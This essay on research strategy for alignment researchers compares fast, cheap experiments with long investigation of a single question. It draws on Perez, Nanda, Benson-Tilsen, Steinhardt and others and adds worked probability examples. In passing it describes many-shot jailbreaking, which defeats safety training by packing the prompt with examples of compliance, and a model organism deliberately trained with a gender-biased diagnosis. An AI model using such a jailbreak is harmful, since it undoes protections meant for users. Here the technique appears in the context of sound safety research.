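# Fast iteration or deep investigation: two competing pieces of advice for alignment researchers

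## What are the two pieces of advice, and do they contradict each other?

Alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act in line with human intentions and values. Experienced researchers give newcomers to the field two pieces of advice that seem to conflict. Some tell them to run many quick, small experiments and to drop a direction soon after it looks unlikely to work. Others tell them to stay with one confusing question for months, or even years, until they understand it. Someone with a year of funding and no track record may not be able to do both.

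### The field and its kinds of work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, where the humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Much current work on alignment concerns large language models, which developers train on large amounts of text to write, translate or summarise.

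A researcher can work on such a model in several ways. Prompting means giving the model an input, such as a question with instructions, and reading the output. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on additional data, which changes the model itself. Reinforcement learning is a form of training that rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Prompting returns an answer in seconds, while reinforcement learning takes longer and needs more computing and more complicated code.

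The third annual *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) uses some 800 links to map the field, but most of the advice concerns five kinds of work. In behavioural experiments, researchers give language models chosen inputs and record what the models do, for example to learn whether a model can tell that someone is testing it. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to show a flaw, so that they can study the flaw or test tools for finding it. The term comes from biology, where researchers study organisms such as fruit flies and mice. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained models to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman, then had an automated auditor try to find the bias.

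Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers it computes between receiving a question and answering it. Oversight researchers look for ways to check AI output that is too long or difficult for people to judge unaided, such as having a second model criticise it. Theorists work mainly with mathematics and concepts. They ask what a value is, or whether a decision rule would reliably keep an agent short-sighted.

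### The two recommendations

Fast iteration means running many short, cheap experiments, choosing each for how much it can teach per hour, and dropping a direction soon after it looks unlikely to work. Ethan Perez, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, advocates this approach. He writes in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) that for highly empirical research, "it's critical to get quick feedback and iterate on ideas rapidly".

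This advice guards against losing months on a doomed direction. In *My research process*, Neel Nanda (2025) counts weeks or months of effort on a failed direction among the largest time sinks for researchers. This can easily happen in machine learning because almost every failed attempt can be blamed on a local problem, such as a bug, a badly chosen setting, or too little data. A researcher can spend a long time working through these explanations one by one without asking whether the idea was any good.

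Deep investigation means staying with one question or unexplained result for months, until the researcher understands its causes. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as tsvibt, advises researchers to "dwell in the fundamental questions of alignment for however long it takes." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks.) He worries that researchers will keep to what they can measure neatly, and may then go for years without questioning the assumptions behind their choice of problems.

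In a more everyday form of the same failure, a researcher misreads a result. Wang and colleagues compared two model organisms that each showed their planted behaviour 71% of the time. In ordinary conversation, one answered normally and the other kept repeating itself because its training had damaged it. The logit lens, a common interpretability tool that turns a model's intermediate computations into words, produced words related to the planted behaviour more often in the healthy model. Someone who had checked only the 71% and then tried the tool on the damaged model might well have blamed the tool rather than the model. None of the eleven earlier pieces of work that Wang and colleagues tabulate reported general chat ability in full.

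Nanda estimates that at least half of all papers are basically useless because their authors were not sceptical enough. One of his most common reasons for dismissing a paper is that its authors never tested a simple, boring explanation. The figure is only his impression, but he also tells researchers to move fast, so at least one advocate of speed takes the lack of scepticism seriously too.

### Who gives the advice, and on what grounds

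Newcomers mostly get this advice from informal sources such as blog posts, mentors' notes to the people they supervise, and recorded conversations. Perez collected tips he had given to others or used himself, along with the working norms he sets for projects he supervises. He gives similar advice in a filmed interview, *How I select alignment research projects*, where he describes testing an idea within a day, sometimes with only a few messages to a model. Nanda (2025), in *How I Think About My Research Process*, draws on his supervision of more than 20 papers and warns that his subjective experience colours his account. *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), a short note by the interpretability researchers Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, offers what they call opinionated thoughts on research taste.

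Some of this writing has since become course material. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student group, ends its introductory course with a week on research and careers. The reading list in *Week 8* includes Perez and Nanda, and one learning objective is to design fast experimental loops. None of the week's objectives concerns how long to stay with a question.

Benson-Tilsen is the most open about the basis for his advice. He had worked on the hard problem for about a decade when he gave himself one day to write the advice down. He says he offers it without evidence or justification and doesn't know whether his mentoring has succeeded.

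All of this advice comes from the experience of people who have done the work. That gives it some value, especially on practical matters such as how long an experiment should take, but it is weak evidence on whether persisting beats switching. None of these writers compares researchers who followed the advice with similar researchers who did not, and people whose habits served them well are the most likely to have an audience for their advice. They also write with particular readers in mind. Nanda observes that some researchers get stuck in rabbit holes while others never start because they are waiting for a perfect opportunity. He asks readers to take the advice that fits their own weakness and ignore the rest, though a newcomer may not yet know which weakness they have.

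### Cycle time, commitment and the stopping rule

The advice to be "fast" or "deep" combines three things that a researcher can choose separately, so the two words don't describe opposite ends of one scale.

Cycle time is the time from having an idea for an experiment to seeing its result. Nanda calls this process a feedback loop, and he calls the loop tight when the cycle time is short. Commitment is how long a researcher stays with one question, whatever the cycle time. A stopping rule is a condition the researcher sets in advance for leaving a direction.

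A researcher's cycle time can be far shorter than her commitment to a question, as an invented example shows. Ines notices that a language model often abandons a correct answer when the user replies "are you sure?", and she wants to know why. In each experiment she rewords the reply, changes the subject of the question or tries another model. An experiment takes forty minutes, so she runs ten a day. After six months, or about 126 working days, she has run about 1,260 experiments on that one question. Her pace would probably satisfy Perez, and she has also investigated a single topic at length.

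Her colleague Tom spends three weeks training a model to see whether a new method makes it more honest. He finds no improvement and moves to another subject the same afternoon. His cycle time is three weeks and his commitment to the subject is barely longer, so his work is both slow and shallow.

Now suppose that Ines wrote herself a stopping rule at the start of January. She will drop the question if, by the end of March, no change to the conversation has moved the rate of abandoned answers by more than ten percentage points. The rule doesn't affect her cycle time, and she carries on if one of her changes does move the rate that much. Without the rule she might have stayed just as long, but she would find it harder to say afterwards whether she had decided to continue or had just drifted.

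Once these three are separated, much of the apparent contradiction goes away, because advocates of depth also want short cycles where they can get them. Benson-Tilsen tells newcomers to invent full proposals for safe AI and then break them, perhaps five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. This is a loop from idea to result, even though it needs no computer. He also wants researchers to examine key questions early and often, because they look in the wrong place for as long as they work under a wrong assumption.

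The agreement is mutual, since Nanda warns that a researcher who constantly switches without exploring anything properly will learn nothing. Depth also doesn't always take months. Anyone who had thought to have an ordinary chat with the damaged model organism would have discovered the damage within a few minutes.

### When to leave a question

The remaining conflict is mainly about when to give up on a question. Suppose that Ines has run more than 400 experiments in two months and still has no explanation. In a comment beneath his post, Perez argues that people who study language models should rarely stay stuck. The technology moves so quickly that there are always easy discoveries to make elsewhere, and being stuck suggests that the easy ones on this problem are gone. Benson-Tilsen might tell Ines that she had picked the wrong question, since hers is a tidy empirical one. But if he thought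 a question was fundamental, he wouldn't count two months without an answer against it.

This difference rests on two judgements. The first is how much a run of failures tells a researcher about a direction. If sound directions would usually have shown some promising results by now, the lack of them is a good reason to leave, but if sound directions often go a year without any, it is only weak evidence. The second is what the researcher would do instead. Perez sees many unexplored problems of real value, so a researcher loses little by leaving one of them. Benson-Tilsen sees a few central problems that hardly anyone is working on, and he thinks a researcher who leaves those for something easier has stopped doing the work that matters.

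Perez and Benson-Tilsen are also, to some extent, talking about different work. Perez writes about experimental research on language models and explicitly excludes interpretability. In the interview, he says his heavily experimental style suits conceptual work less well, because the uncertainty there is often about what would be worth showing, which experiments can't settle. He recalls that his colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week just thinking about which model organisms they should build. Benson-Tilsen addresses only people who want to attack what he considers the core of the problem. In a comment on his own post, he writes that most of today's leading work hardly counts as alignment research, though he grants that some of it helps make the risks clear to other people.

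The disagreement remains despite this difference in scope, because many newcomers have not yet chosen a kind of work, and their working habits will affect the choice. A researcher who insists on seeing results by tomorrow morning will tend to pick questions that can produce them that quickly. Benson-Tilsen's streetlight complaint is about this tendency. As Ines shows, a researcher can combine short cycles with long commitment, but only on questions that allow short cycles. People disagree about whether the most important questions in alignment do.

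## What do advocates of fast iteration tell researchers to do, and why?

Perez makes the most detailed case for speed. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, he gives rough weights to the skills he looks for in collaborators. Getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70%, split into 45% for implementation speed and 25% for the ability to get things to work, which includes finding out why something failed and fixing it. Setting the project's direction counts for 20%, clear communication for 5%, and everything else, such as being a good teammate, for the last 5%.

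As an example of implementation speed, Perez describes agreeing with a collaborator one day that an idea is worth trying, and hearing from them the next day whether it worked. A collaborator who does this well produces more results in a week than the two could discuss in an hour's meeting. Perez doesn't think this takes unusual talent. He was bad at it about six months into his research career, and he expects most people to get good at most of the skills on his list after 6 to 18 months of practice.

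The weights depend on a division of labour, though. Perez often sets the direction for junior collaborators, so he judges them more on execution. A newcomer without a supervisor has to choose the direction alone, and quick work on a badly chosen question isn't worth much.

### From chat messages to reinforcement learning

Perez tells researchers to try the versions of an idea in a fixed order, starting with the one that takes the least effort, and to skip a step only for a very strong reason. Suppose Ines, the invented researcher whose model abandons correct answers, stops trying to explain the behaviour and tries to fix it instead. She wants a model that keeps a correct answer when the user replies "are you sure?" but still gives up a wrong one.

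The researcher starts in an ordinary chat window and sends between 10 and 100 messages to several models. When a model gives in, she rewrites her instructions, perhaps telling it to check its working again before it replies. If instructions aren't enough, she adds one to ten examples of the behaviour she wants, then as many as the prompt will hold.

Her next step is best-of-N sampling, which means asking the model for several replies and keeping the one a scoring model rates highest. If only 30% of the model's replies handle the challenge well, and the replies are independent, the chance that at least one of eight is good is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. With a reliable scorer, Ines gets most of what she wants without training anything.

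She also sees which replies her scorer rates highly. Suppose the top-rated replies all repeat the original answer, because the scorer rewards repeating it whether it is right or wrong. She can fix the scorer in an hour. If she had started with reinforcement learning, she would have trained the model to repeat its answers and might have noticed only days later. Perez recommends trying best-of-N before reinforcement learning partly because it exposes this kind of mistake.

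She fine-tunes only at this point. Perez suggests checking that the model's loss on test data, a measure of its error, falls below the loss from guessing. The model has two options, keeping the answer or changing it, so guessing gives a loss of −ln 0.5, about 0.69. Reinforcement learning, the slowest and most complicated method, is the last resort.

Some well-known work began near the bottom of this ladder. Many-shot jailbreaking gets past a model's safety training by filling the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. According to Hughes and Perez (2025), in *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, it started as about 50 lines of code in a notebook, a document in which a programmer runs code piece by piece. They call this stage de-risking, which means finding out with little work whether something can work before building it in full. Perez spends about 75%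 of his working time on it. But a commenter under their post warns that fine-tuning on fewer than 1,000 examples isn't very informative, so Ines shouldn't drop her idea just because a tiny training run failed.

### Sixteen hours and the twentieth idea

Perez sets a limit of about 16 hours for experiments that a researcher runs often, which lets the researcher start a run in the evening, read the result in the morning and write the next experiment during the day. A 30-hour run that starts at six in the evening ends at midnight the following day, so she gets a result only every second morning.

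Much of his practical advice is about getting under this limit. A researcher can use a smaller model, shorten the prompts, or cut the test set to 1,000 examples, or even 300. He wouldn't go lower, because 300 was the fewest that gave clean trends in some of his earlier experiments. Smaller test sets give less precise results. For a behaviour that occurs about half the time, the 95% margin of error is roughly three percentage points with 1,000 examples and six with 300. Ines could use the smaller set to look for a change of twenty points, but not three.

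Perez recommends running many experiments because researchers often have plenty of reasonable ideas and no way to tell in advance which will work, so the first success may be the fifth or the twentieth idea they try. Testing twenty ideas takes four working weeks at one a day, but at three weeks each it takes 60 weeks, which is longer than a one-year grant. He adds that people who run many experiments get better at choosing them and stay motivated because something works more often. He takes the underlying rule, to reduce uncertainty as fast as possible, from the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt.

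Quick testers do better in this arithmetic only if they can recognise a working idea from a one-day test. This is often plausible with language models, since researchers can look at what the model does. Perez says his workflow may not carry over directly to interpretability.

### Choosing a project in a day

Perez chooses what to work on in much the same way. In his interview on project selection, he describes working top-down, where he picks a problem and looks for an approach to it, and bottom-up, where he notices that a technique seems to be working, pushes it further, and figures out along the way what problem it might help with. After a day of experiments, he writes up the results and the motivation, sends them to colleagues, and uses their reactions to decide whether to go on. If the direction turns out not to matter, he has lost a day. He finds this most useful just after a new model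 or capability appears, when nobody has yet made the easy discoveries.

He regards a project as suspect if one experiment takes more than a day, and more so if it takes over a week or if the first result requires a month of preparation. But he allows exceptions, and gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A capable team at OpenAI plausibly worked on it for many months before it succeeded, and it became a standard way of training chat models.

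He warns most about projects that make some progress but never produce a clear result. To get out of them, he keeps in mind what else he could be doing. He was once paying a data company, Surge, to write test questions that would reveal whether models say they want power, and each round took about a week. One Friday he told his collaborators that he would get language models to write the questions instead, and by the end of the weekend he had hundreds of working tests. This had been a side project taking about a fifth of his time, but the results were so much better than those of his main project that he switched. He could easily drop his main project when something better came along, a quality that *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* (2023), a checklist on the forum LessWrong, lists as "leaveability".

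Perez, the strongest advocate of speed, still advises beginners to work full-time on one project rather than copy the side project. He thinks a first-time researcher who spends 20 hours a week on a project produces close to nothing, because meetings, reading and learning the code use up the time. A 30-hour week might leave ten useful hours. He suggests that beginners learn about alternatives through conversations and two-page outlines, and pause their project for a week if one of those looks worth testing.

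A commenter under the interview objected that starting from whatever is quick and whatever other people are talking about reliably produces publications, but mostly ones that somebody else would have written anyway. Perez replied that they probably disagree about what alignment research lacks. He thinks some promising research agendas have too few people to carry them out, and that one fast team could double the good work on such an agenda. He conceded that his approach is wrong for anyone who finds the existing agendas unpromising. His answer is fair, but it means that newcomers need a view on the existing agendas before deciding whether to take his advice, and forming one takes some of the reading he wants them to cut short. He has seen many junior researchers spend a month reading and come away discouraged by other people's criticisms.

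### Nanda's question about doomed directions

Nanda gives similar advice for interpretability, which Perez sets aside. Experiments there can be even quicker. In a comment on Hughes and Perez's post, Nanda notes that the gap between experiments is often a few minutes or even seconds, and that almost an entire project may consist of de-risking.

He tells researchers to rank experiments by how much information they yield per unit of time. He cares so much about the time from idea to result because researchers begin a project confused, and what they should ask next depends on what they learn from the last experiment. They can't run those steps in parallel, so extra computers don't help. A puzzle that takes 30 steps needs about four working days if each step takes an hour, and six weeks if each takes a day.

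Nanda recommends that researchers ask how they could find out as fast as possible if a direction is doomed, so that they don't waste months on it. The researcher identifies a confident prediction of her hypothesis, or the assumption that makes the subject interesting, and runs the crudest experiment that could prove it wrong. Suppose Ines believes that her model changes its answer when asked "are you sure?" because it treats the question as evidence that it made a mistake. Then a neutral reply, such as "please repeat your answer", should rarely lead to a different answer. If the model changes its answer just as often, she has learned within an hour that her explanation is probably wrong. Nanda prefers several rough tests from different angles to one elaborate test.

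He also warns that people who hurry can write sloppy code and lose more time to bugs than they saved. Hughes and Perez say the same of notebooks, where a researcher can easily run code in the wrong order, and they point out that one bug can mean repeating days or weeks of experiments. They switch to structured, reviewed code once an idea has survived its first tests and the project is growing. Changing direction often can also do harm, as Nanda's warning about learning nothing implies. He recommends separating deciding from doing. A researcher reviews her priorities at least once a day, with a longer review each week, and in between carries out the plan without worrying about whether it is the best one.

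Nanda qualifies his advice to move fast, depending on the stage of the project. Late in a project, when the researcher knows what matters, a slow experiment that settles the question may be the right one. For the early stages, he warns against accepting the first plausible explanation, as an advocate of depth might, because the truth is usually something the researcher hasn't thought of yet.

### Early contact with reality

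Lawrence Chan (2023), in *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)*, describes the newcomer all this advice is meant to help. She reads a few papers that her friends are excited about, forms an ambitious hypothesis and spends months on a detailed plan. Then she discovers that the methods she meant to combine don't work nearly as well as she expected. Chan wants her to "touch reality" much earlier, by getting concrete feedback that could show she is wrong. This can come from an experiment or from a formal theory precise enough to prove new theorems with. Writing code or inventing notation isn't enough by itself.

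He gives four reasons. A newcomer's own ideas are probably bad, because she doesn't yet know the field. Other people's ideas may be bad too, since many papers claim more than their results support. Even a sound method may depend on details its inventors never wrote down, and errors accumulate when she combines several unfamiliar methods. Finally, she needs a concrete example to get useful feedback, because otherwise she and her adviser may each wrongly believe they have understood the other.

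Chan learned this from his own failures. In late 2016 and early 2017 he spent a month on tree-structured recurrent neural networks, which process a sentence along the branches of its grammar rather than word by word. He thought it was obvious that language should have the shape of a tree. He spent most of the month tidying code instead of running experiments. The idea was wrong, and he thinks he would have noticed much sooner if he had trained small models on simple tasks designed to suit the method.

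Chan's other failure lasted longer. At the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, he spent several months on a system that would learn what people value by choosing which questions to ask them. It relied on Bayesian neural networks, which are meant to estimate how uncertain their predictions are. Impressive papers by well-known professors had made him and many of his colleagues optimistic, but the project failed. A few months later, an engineer at the centre found that many Bayesian neural network algorithms, including the one Chan had used, often failed to approximate simple four-dimensional distributions.

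This is better evidence than the story about trees, in which Chan is guessing what a small test would have shown. In this case somebody ran a small test, and it exposed a weakness in the method he had spent months on.

Scott Emmons, however, warned in a comment on the post that improvements on toy examples often fail to carry over to real ones. He said this is why many reinforcement learning papers describe methods that don't really work. He would spend basically no time on toy experiments for an idea whose value is mainly empirical, such as a change to a network's design. Chan accepted the caution and added a note to his post.

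Emmons worries mainly about successes on toy problems, whereas Chan's best example is a failure on one. If an algorithm can't approximate a simple distribution in four dimensions, there is little reason to trust it inside a large network, but Chan would have learned much less if it had passed that test. Emmons also suggests keeping the experiment simple without making it a toy. For instance, a researcher might write a good prompt for a capable language model rather than train one of her own. Perez's ladder already works like this, because Ines sends her first messages to the kind of model she hopes to improve.

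Chan thinks people put off early tests mainly because tasks like cleaning data are dull and discussing ideas is more fun. He once postponed a project's experiments by a month and a half. He says other researchers make the opposite mistake of trusting results alone and refusing to form any theory of why things happen, so they search almost blindly and make only small improvements. He considers this mistake less common among people who come to machine learning through alignment forums.

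### Why researchers hold on to failing ideas

Chan also blames a feeling that John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had described a few days earlier in *The Feeling of Idea Scarcity* (2022). In Wentworth's story, Alice has her first big idea and spends months on it. When signs appear that it won't work, she makes excuses, telling herself that earlier failed attempts were different or that the obstacle may not matter. Wentworth disagrees with the usual advice to overcome her attachment and move on, because most people don't have that much control over their emotions, and when Alice fails to let go, she has one more thing to feel bad about.

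He thinks she is attached to the idea because it is the only promising one she has ever had, and without it she would have none. He therefore tells her to find more ideas before she gives this one up. He had a similar experience in high school, when he thought he had found an efficient way to factor whole numbers, a famous unsolved problem. When he noticed that one step didn't work, he told himself it was unimportant. He found later ideas easier to abandon because by then he expected to have others. Perez similarly says that it's easier to leave a project for something more exciting than because it is failing.

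Some readers had the opposite problem. One, posting as DragonGod, finds it "way too easy" to abandon ideas, has more than 10,000 words of unpublished drafts, and wishes he could stick with anything for months. Another, Ilio, recognised the feeling. Wentworth's remedy doesn't help them and could make the problem worse, because each new idea gives them another reason to drop the current one.

A third reader, porby, keeps several lines of research going at once and often works on two in a day, so an idea that is failing just becomes boring. The full benefit, porby suspects, comes only after a few failures, or a few dozen. Dividing time this way also conflicts with Perez's estimate of how little a beginner achieves part-time. A beginner can probably get much of the benefit from a written list of other things to try, which takes far less work than a second project.

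### When AI agents run the experiments

Perez published his weights in February 2024, when people still did most of the implementing themselves. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026), David Demitri Africa predicted that within 6 to 12 months AI would almost fully automate well-specified technical work in alignment, such as implementing a method from a paper or running an experiment with clearly defined settings. He concluded that funders should stop paying for the capacity to implement and look for people with good judgement about what to work on. If Africa is right, 45% is too much weight to put on a newcomer's own speed at writing code.

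The argument for trying many things still holds when ideas are easy to implement, because researchers can get to the twentieth idea with less work. Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI agents working as alignment researchers had found ways to make models less deceptive, and that the best of these beat ideas from experienced human researchers. *takes on automating alignment* (2026) discusses an earlier Anthropic experiment in which agents also outperformed people. It suggests that the agents may have won because they could run more experiments, and that people might have done better with the same number.

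In that earlier experiment, the agents were trying to raise a score, so they could tell after each attempt whether they were making progress. Many questions in alignment have no such score. Africa thinks most of the research agendas he is considering are stuck at an earlier stage, where someone has to turn a vague worry into a question precise enough to test. He expects AI to give only modest help with that before late 2027.

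## How much does a failed quick experiment tell you?

The advice to test quickly and leave early is sound only if a failed test is a good reason to leave. Perez takes his rule about reducing uncertainty from Jacob Steinhardt, who examines this question in an essay on research as a stochastic decision process (a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance). Steinhardt begins with a simple case in which one failure ends the project, then explains why most real failures are much weaker reasons to stop.

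### A project whose parts must all succeed

Steinhardt imagines a project with several parts, such as a proof that needs three intermediate results. Any part might fail, and if one does, the whole plan fails. He used to start with the easiest part. Often he would finish all the easy parts, then hit an obstacle in the hard one that forced him to scrap the plan and most of his work.

Starting with the hardest part isn't always better, because a part can be hard without being risky. A long but familiar calculation may take days and still be almost certain to succeed, so it's better to try something quick and unfamiliar first. Steinhardt therefore sorts the parts by how much he would learn from each per unit of time, which he measures in two ways.

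One way to decide which step to do first is to count the time that an early failure saves. Suppose the researcher finds out whether a step has worked only when she finishes it. In Steinhardt's example, an easy step has a 90% chance of success and takes 30 minutes, while a hard step has a 40% chance and takes four hours. Doing the easy step first gives her a 10% chance of avoiding the 240-minute hard step, which saves 24 minutes on average. Doing the hard step first gives her a 60% chance of avoiding the 30-minute easy step, which saves 18 minutes on average. She should therefore start with the easy step, which makes her expected working time 246 minutes instead of 252.

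Steinhardt thought this method would become unmanageable with more steps, because she would have to compare every possible order, and there are 3,628,800 ways to arrange ten steps. If the steps are independent, she doesn't have to. Take two neighbouring steps, A and B. With A first, they take T_A + p_A·T_B on average, since she reaches B only if A succeeds. With B first, they take T_B + p_B·T_A. Swapping them makes no difference to the rest of the plan, because she gets to the later steps only if both succeed. So A should come first when

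T_A + p_A·T_B < T_B + p_B·T_A,

which rearranges to

(1 − p_A)/T_A > (1 − p_B)/T_B.

If a plan doesn't run from the highest value of (1 − p)/T to the lowest, some neighbouring pair is in the wrong order, and swapping that pair shortens the expected time. She can repeat this until the steps are sorted, so the sorted order has the shortest expected time. In the example, the easy step scores 0.20 per hour and the hard one 0.15. The rule is older than Steinhardt's essay. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues, 2021) traces it to independent discoveries published in 1960 and 1969.

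Steinhardt's other measure is the failure rate. He supposes that a fatal flaw can appear at any moment during a step, at a constant rate λ. The chance p of getting through a step of length T without one is then e^(−λT), so λ = ln(1/p)/T. The easy step has a rate of ln(1/0.9)/0.5, or about 0.21 per hour, and the hard step has a rate of ln(1/0.4)/4, or about 0.23. Sorting the steps by this rate now puts the hard step first by a small margin.

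The rules give different answers because they rest on different assumptions about when she learns of a failure. If she can stop a failing step early, the hard step takes 157 minutes on average instead of 240. The easy step rarely fails, so its average time drops only from 30 minutes to 28. The average time is (1 − p)/λ, so dividing the chance of failure, 1 − p, by the average time gives λ. Both rules therefore divide the chance of failure by the time a step takes, but one uses the full time and the other uses the average.

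Steinhardt says that neither assumption is quite right and that his numbers are made up. The order matters little in this example, since the better choice saves six minutes under one assumption and about one under the other. It matters more in another of his examples, where one task takes 12 hours with a 90% chance of success and another takes two hours with a 65% chance. Doing the short, risky task first cuts the expected time from 13.8 hours to 9.8. He estimates that sorting makes a researcher two to three times as efficient, a larger gain than either example shows. His evidence is that, after more than a year of little progress, he began finishing a project every four months on average, though he had changed other habits too.

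### De-risking, ceilings and baselines

A researcher often can't choose the order freely, because nobody can train a model on a dataset that doesn't exist yet. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025), a review of two decades of work, reports that finding the best order becomes NP-complete when some steps must come before others in complicated ways, or when their results depend on one another, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A researcher with five steps could still compare all 120 orders, but she couldn't postpone the long preparation if it had to come first.

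Steinhardt avoids this problem by de-risking all the parts, as far as he can, before building any of them. With a dataset, he would first download a few thousand examples, read several of them and compute some summary statistics. If the data are unsuitable, he finds out before spending days storing and formatting the whole dataset.

He also uses ceilings and baselines. A ceiling is an upper limit on how well a system could perform, and a researcher can often measure it by cheating on one component. Suppose Ines wants her model to keep correct answers and give up wrong ones when challenged, so she plans to build a detector that tells the model which answers are wrong. Before building it, she can give the model the answer key. If the model then responds properly to 62% of challenges, no detector used in the same way is likely to do much better.

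A baseline is the performance of a simple or ready-made method. If Ines gets 58% just by telling the model to check its working, she can expect a perfect detector to add about four percentage points, and a real one less. She learns this without building the detector. Steinhardt warns against cheating on a component when it is the main source of doubt. If Ines mostly doubted that anyone could build the detector, the answer key wouldn't help her.

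Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford University, similarly teaches students to separate the core of a question from its periphery, meaning everything they can fake or leave out for now. In *Velocity in Research*, Liu and Gillespie adapt his slides and describe students trying to improve a model that links sound, images and text by giving it two frames from each video. After two weeks, the students are still downloading videos. The slides recommend changing the model first and feeding it two blank images. This would show whether the changed model runs, but the students would need at least some real videos to learn whether it had improved.

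### What a failure rules out

In Steinhardt's simple model, a failed step is final, but later in the essay he says that a failed experiment usually gives little information by itself. A researcher who says "I tried X and it didn't work" may have tried only 0.1% of the ways to carry out X.

His arithmetic for a three-step approach shows how this can happen. With ten ways to do each step, there are 1,000 combinations. If she can test each step separately, she needs at most 30 trials. But often she can't, because how well one step works affects what the next one needs, or because an experiment gives no signal until she gets several things right at once. Each attempt then tests one of the 1,000 combinations.

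Steinhardt once spent months trying different approaches to a problem before he realised they were all failing for the same reason. Within a couple of weeks, he had already had all the data he needed to see this. Now he asks why each attempt failed, so that he can avoid approaches with the same flaw or find a way around it.

To rule out an approach, Steinhardt wants an argument that it is doomed. Losing motivation after a few attempts or feeling that the idea won't work isn't enough. In mathematics, a counterexample can provide this argument. If a proof technique would work equally well for a second statement, and someone finds a counterexample to that statement, the technique must be faulty, however cleverly the researcher carries it out. When he feels pessimistic about an approach, Steinhardt tries to prove that it can't work, and if he fails, he often becomes more optimistic.

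Ines can look for a similar argument when twenty different instructions have failed to make her model keep its correct answers. She shows the model its old answers in new conversations and asks which are right. If it does no better than guessing, all twenty instructions plausibly failed because the model can't tell which answers to keep, and she has learned more than she would have by trying another instruction.

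### Working out how much to believe a failure

The value of a failure depends on the sensitivity of the test, which is the probability that a quick experiment gives a positive result when the direction is in fact sound. An invented example shows how much this matters. Ines gives a new direction a 20% chance of being sound. A dead direction would still pass her test 5% of the time, by luck or through a mistake. If the sensitivity is s, a sound direction fails with probability 1 − s and a dead one with probability 0.95. By Bayes' rule, her belief after one failure should be

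0.2(1 − s) / [0.2(1 − s) + 0.8 × 0.95].

With a sensitivity of 30%, this is 0.14/0.90, or about 16%. With a sensitivity of 90%, it is 0.02/0.78, or about 3%.

| What Ines sees | Belief if sensitivity is 30% | Belief if sensitivity is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 20% | 20% |
| One failure | 16% | 3% |
| Five independent failures | 5% | below 0.001% |
| Five failures with one shared fault | 16% | 3% |
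| One pass | 60% | 82% |

A single failure of the weak test hardly changes her confidence, so she would be wrong to rule the direction out, but a pass triples it. Quick, crude tests can therefore be good at finding ideas that work even when they are poor at ruling out the rest. This may not matter to someone who has twenty ideas and wants only one success, but it should matter to someone who wants to know whether one important idea is sound.

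Repeating the test helps only if the failures are independent. Suppose all five experiments use the same code and must pass or fail together. The last four results then add nothing, and her belief stays near 16%. Finding the cause of the failures would help much more. If she finds a bug that would have made any direction fail, she can disregard the results and go back to 20%. If she finds an obstacle that no version of the idea could avoid, she can drop the idea.

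Ines won't know the sensitivity exactly, but she can often tell when it is low, for example when she is looking for a three-point improvement with only 300 questions. Perez's ladder of methods offers some protection against false negatives, because an idea that fails as an instruction may still work with fine-tuning. Interpretability research produced a real false negative when an early test on Othello-GPT, a model trained on moves in a board game, missed a simple internal structure that later work found.

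A slower test can be the more efficient choice. Ines would need seven independent failures on a test with 30% sensitivity to lower her belief to about 3%, but only one on a test with 90% sensitivity. If the crude test takes an hour and the better one takes a seven-hour day, the two approaches take about the same time, but with the better test she doesn't have to worry about whether seven failures share a fault.

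### Bernstein's swamp and Perez's reply

In his slides *Velocity in Research*, Bernstein divides research into vectoring, which means identifying the biggest risk in a project, and velocity, which means reducing that risk rapidly. Velocity differs from progress. A student who tries many creative ideas in a week and sees them all fail has made little progress, but her velocity is high because she has learned a lot.

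Bernstein thinks that nearly every project has a "swamp", a long stretch in which it is stuck because, for example, the model performs badly or engineering problems keep appearing. He wants researchers to try many ideas quickly until they get out. In their version of the slides, Liu and Gillespie warn against switching projects instead. They say that people typically switch after a week in the swamp, believing they have found a fatal flaw, and that the next project will have a swamp too. Miranda (2026), in a short piece of research advice, likewise argues that people who switch because they are stuck will get stuck again, since research itself gets people stuck.

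A commenter under *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* recommended Bernstein's approach over Steinhardt's for empirical alignment work. The commenter argued that abstract ideas in deep learning are hard, perhaps impossible, to falsify, and that failing to make one idea work teaches researchers little they can apply elsewhere. The commenter therefore advised trying many distinct approaches until one yields a deep insight that generalises.

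Steinhardt would agree that one failure is weak evidence. He responds by looking for its cause, while the commenter would move to a different approach. The arithmetic above supports trying distinct approaches, because they are less likely to share a flaw. But a researcher who never asks why attempts fail can spend months, as Steinhardt did, on attempts that look different but have the same flaw.

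In reply to this comment, Perez wrote that language-model researchers should rarely stay stuck while there are easier problems elsewhere. He agreed that speed helps people get through a swamp when they really need to solve a particular problem. But by his argument, it can be right to leave a direction that might still work if the alternatives are good enough. Bernstein also weighs the old direction against the alternatives, but he expects the alternatives to be worse than they look to someone who is stuck.

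### Comparing a direction with its alternatives

Economists have studied this comparison as a search problem. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes a searcher with several closed boxes. Each contains an uncertain reward and costs something to open, and she can keep only the best reward she finds. Each box has a reservation price, which is the guaranteed reward that would leave her indifferent between taking it and opening the box. She opens the box with the highest reservation price first, and stops when the best reward she has found exceeds the reservation price of every closed box, regardless of what she has already spent.

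If a box holds a reward R with probability p and nothing otherwise, and costs c to open, its reservation price is R − c/p, ignoring delays. When all the rewards are equal, the searcher starts with the box that has the highest chance of success per unit of cost. Steinhardt's ordering starts with the part of a project that has the highest chance of failure per hour. The orderings differ because a search among alternatives can stop at the first success, whereas a project fails as soon as any necessary part does.

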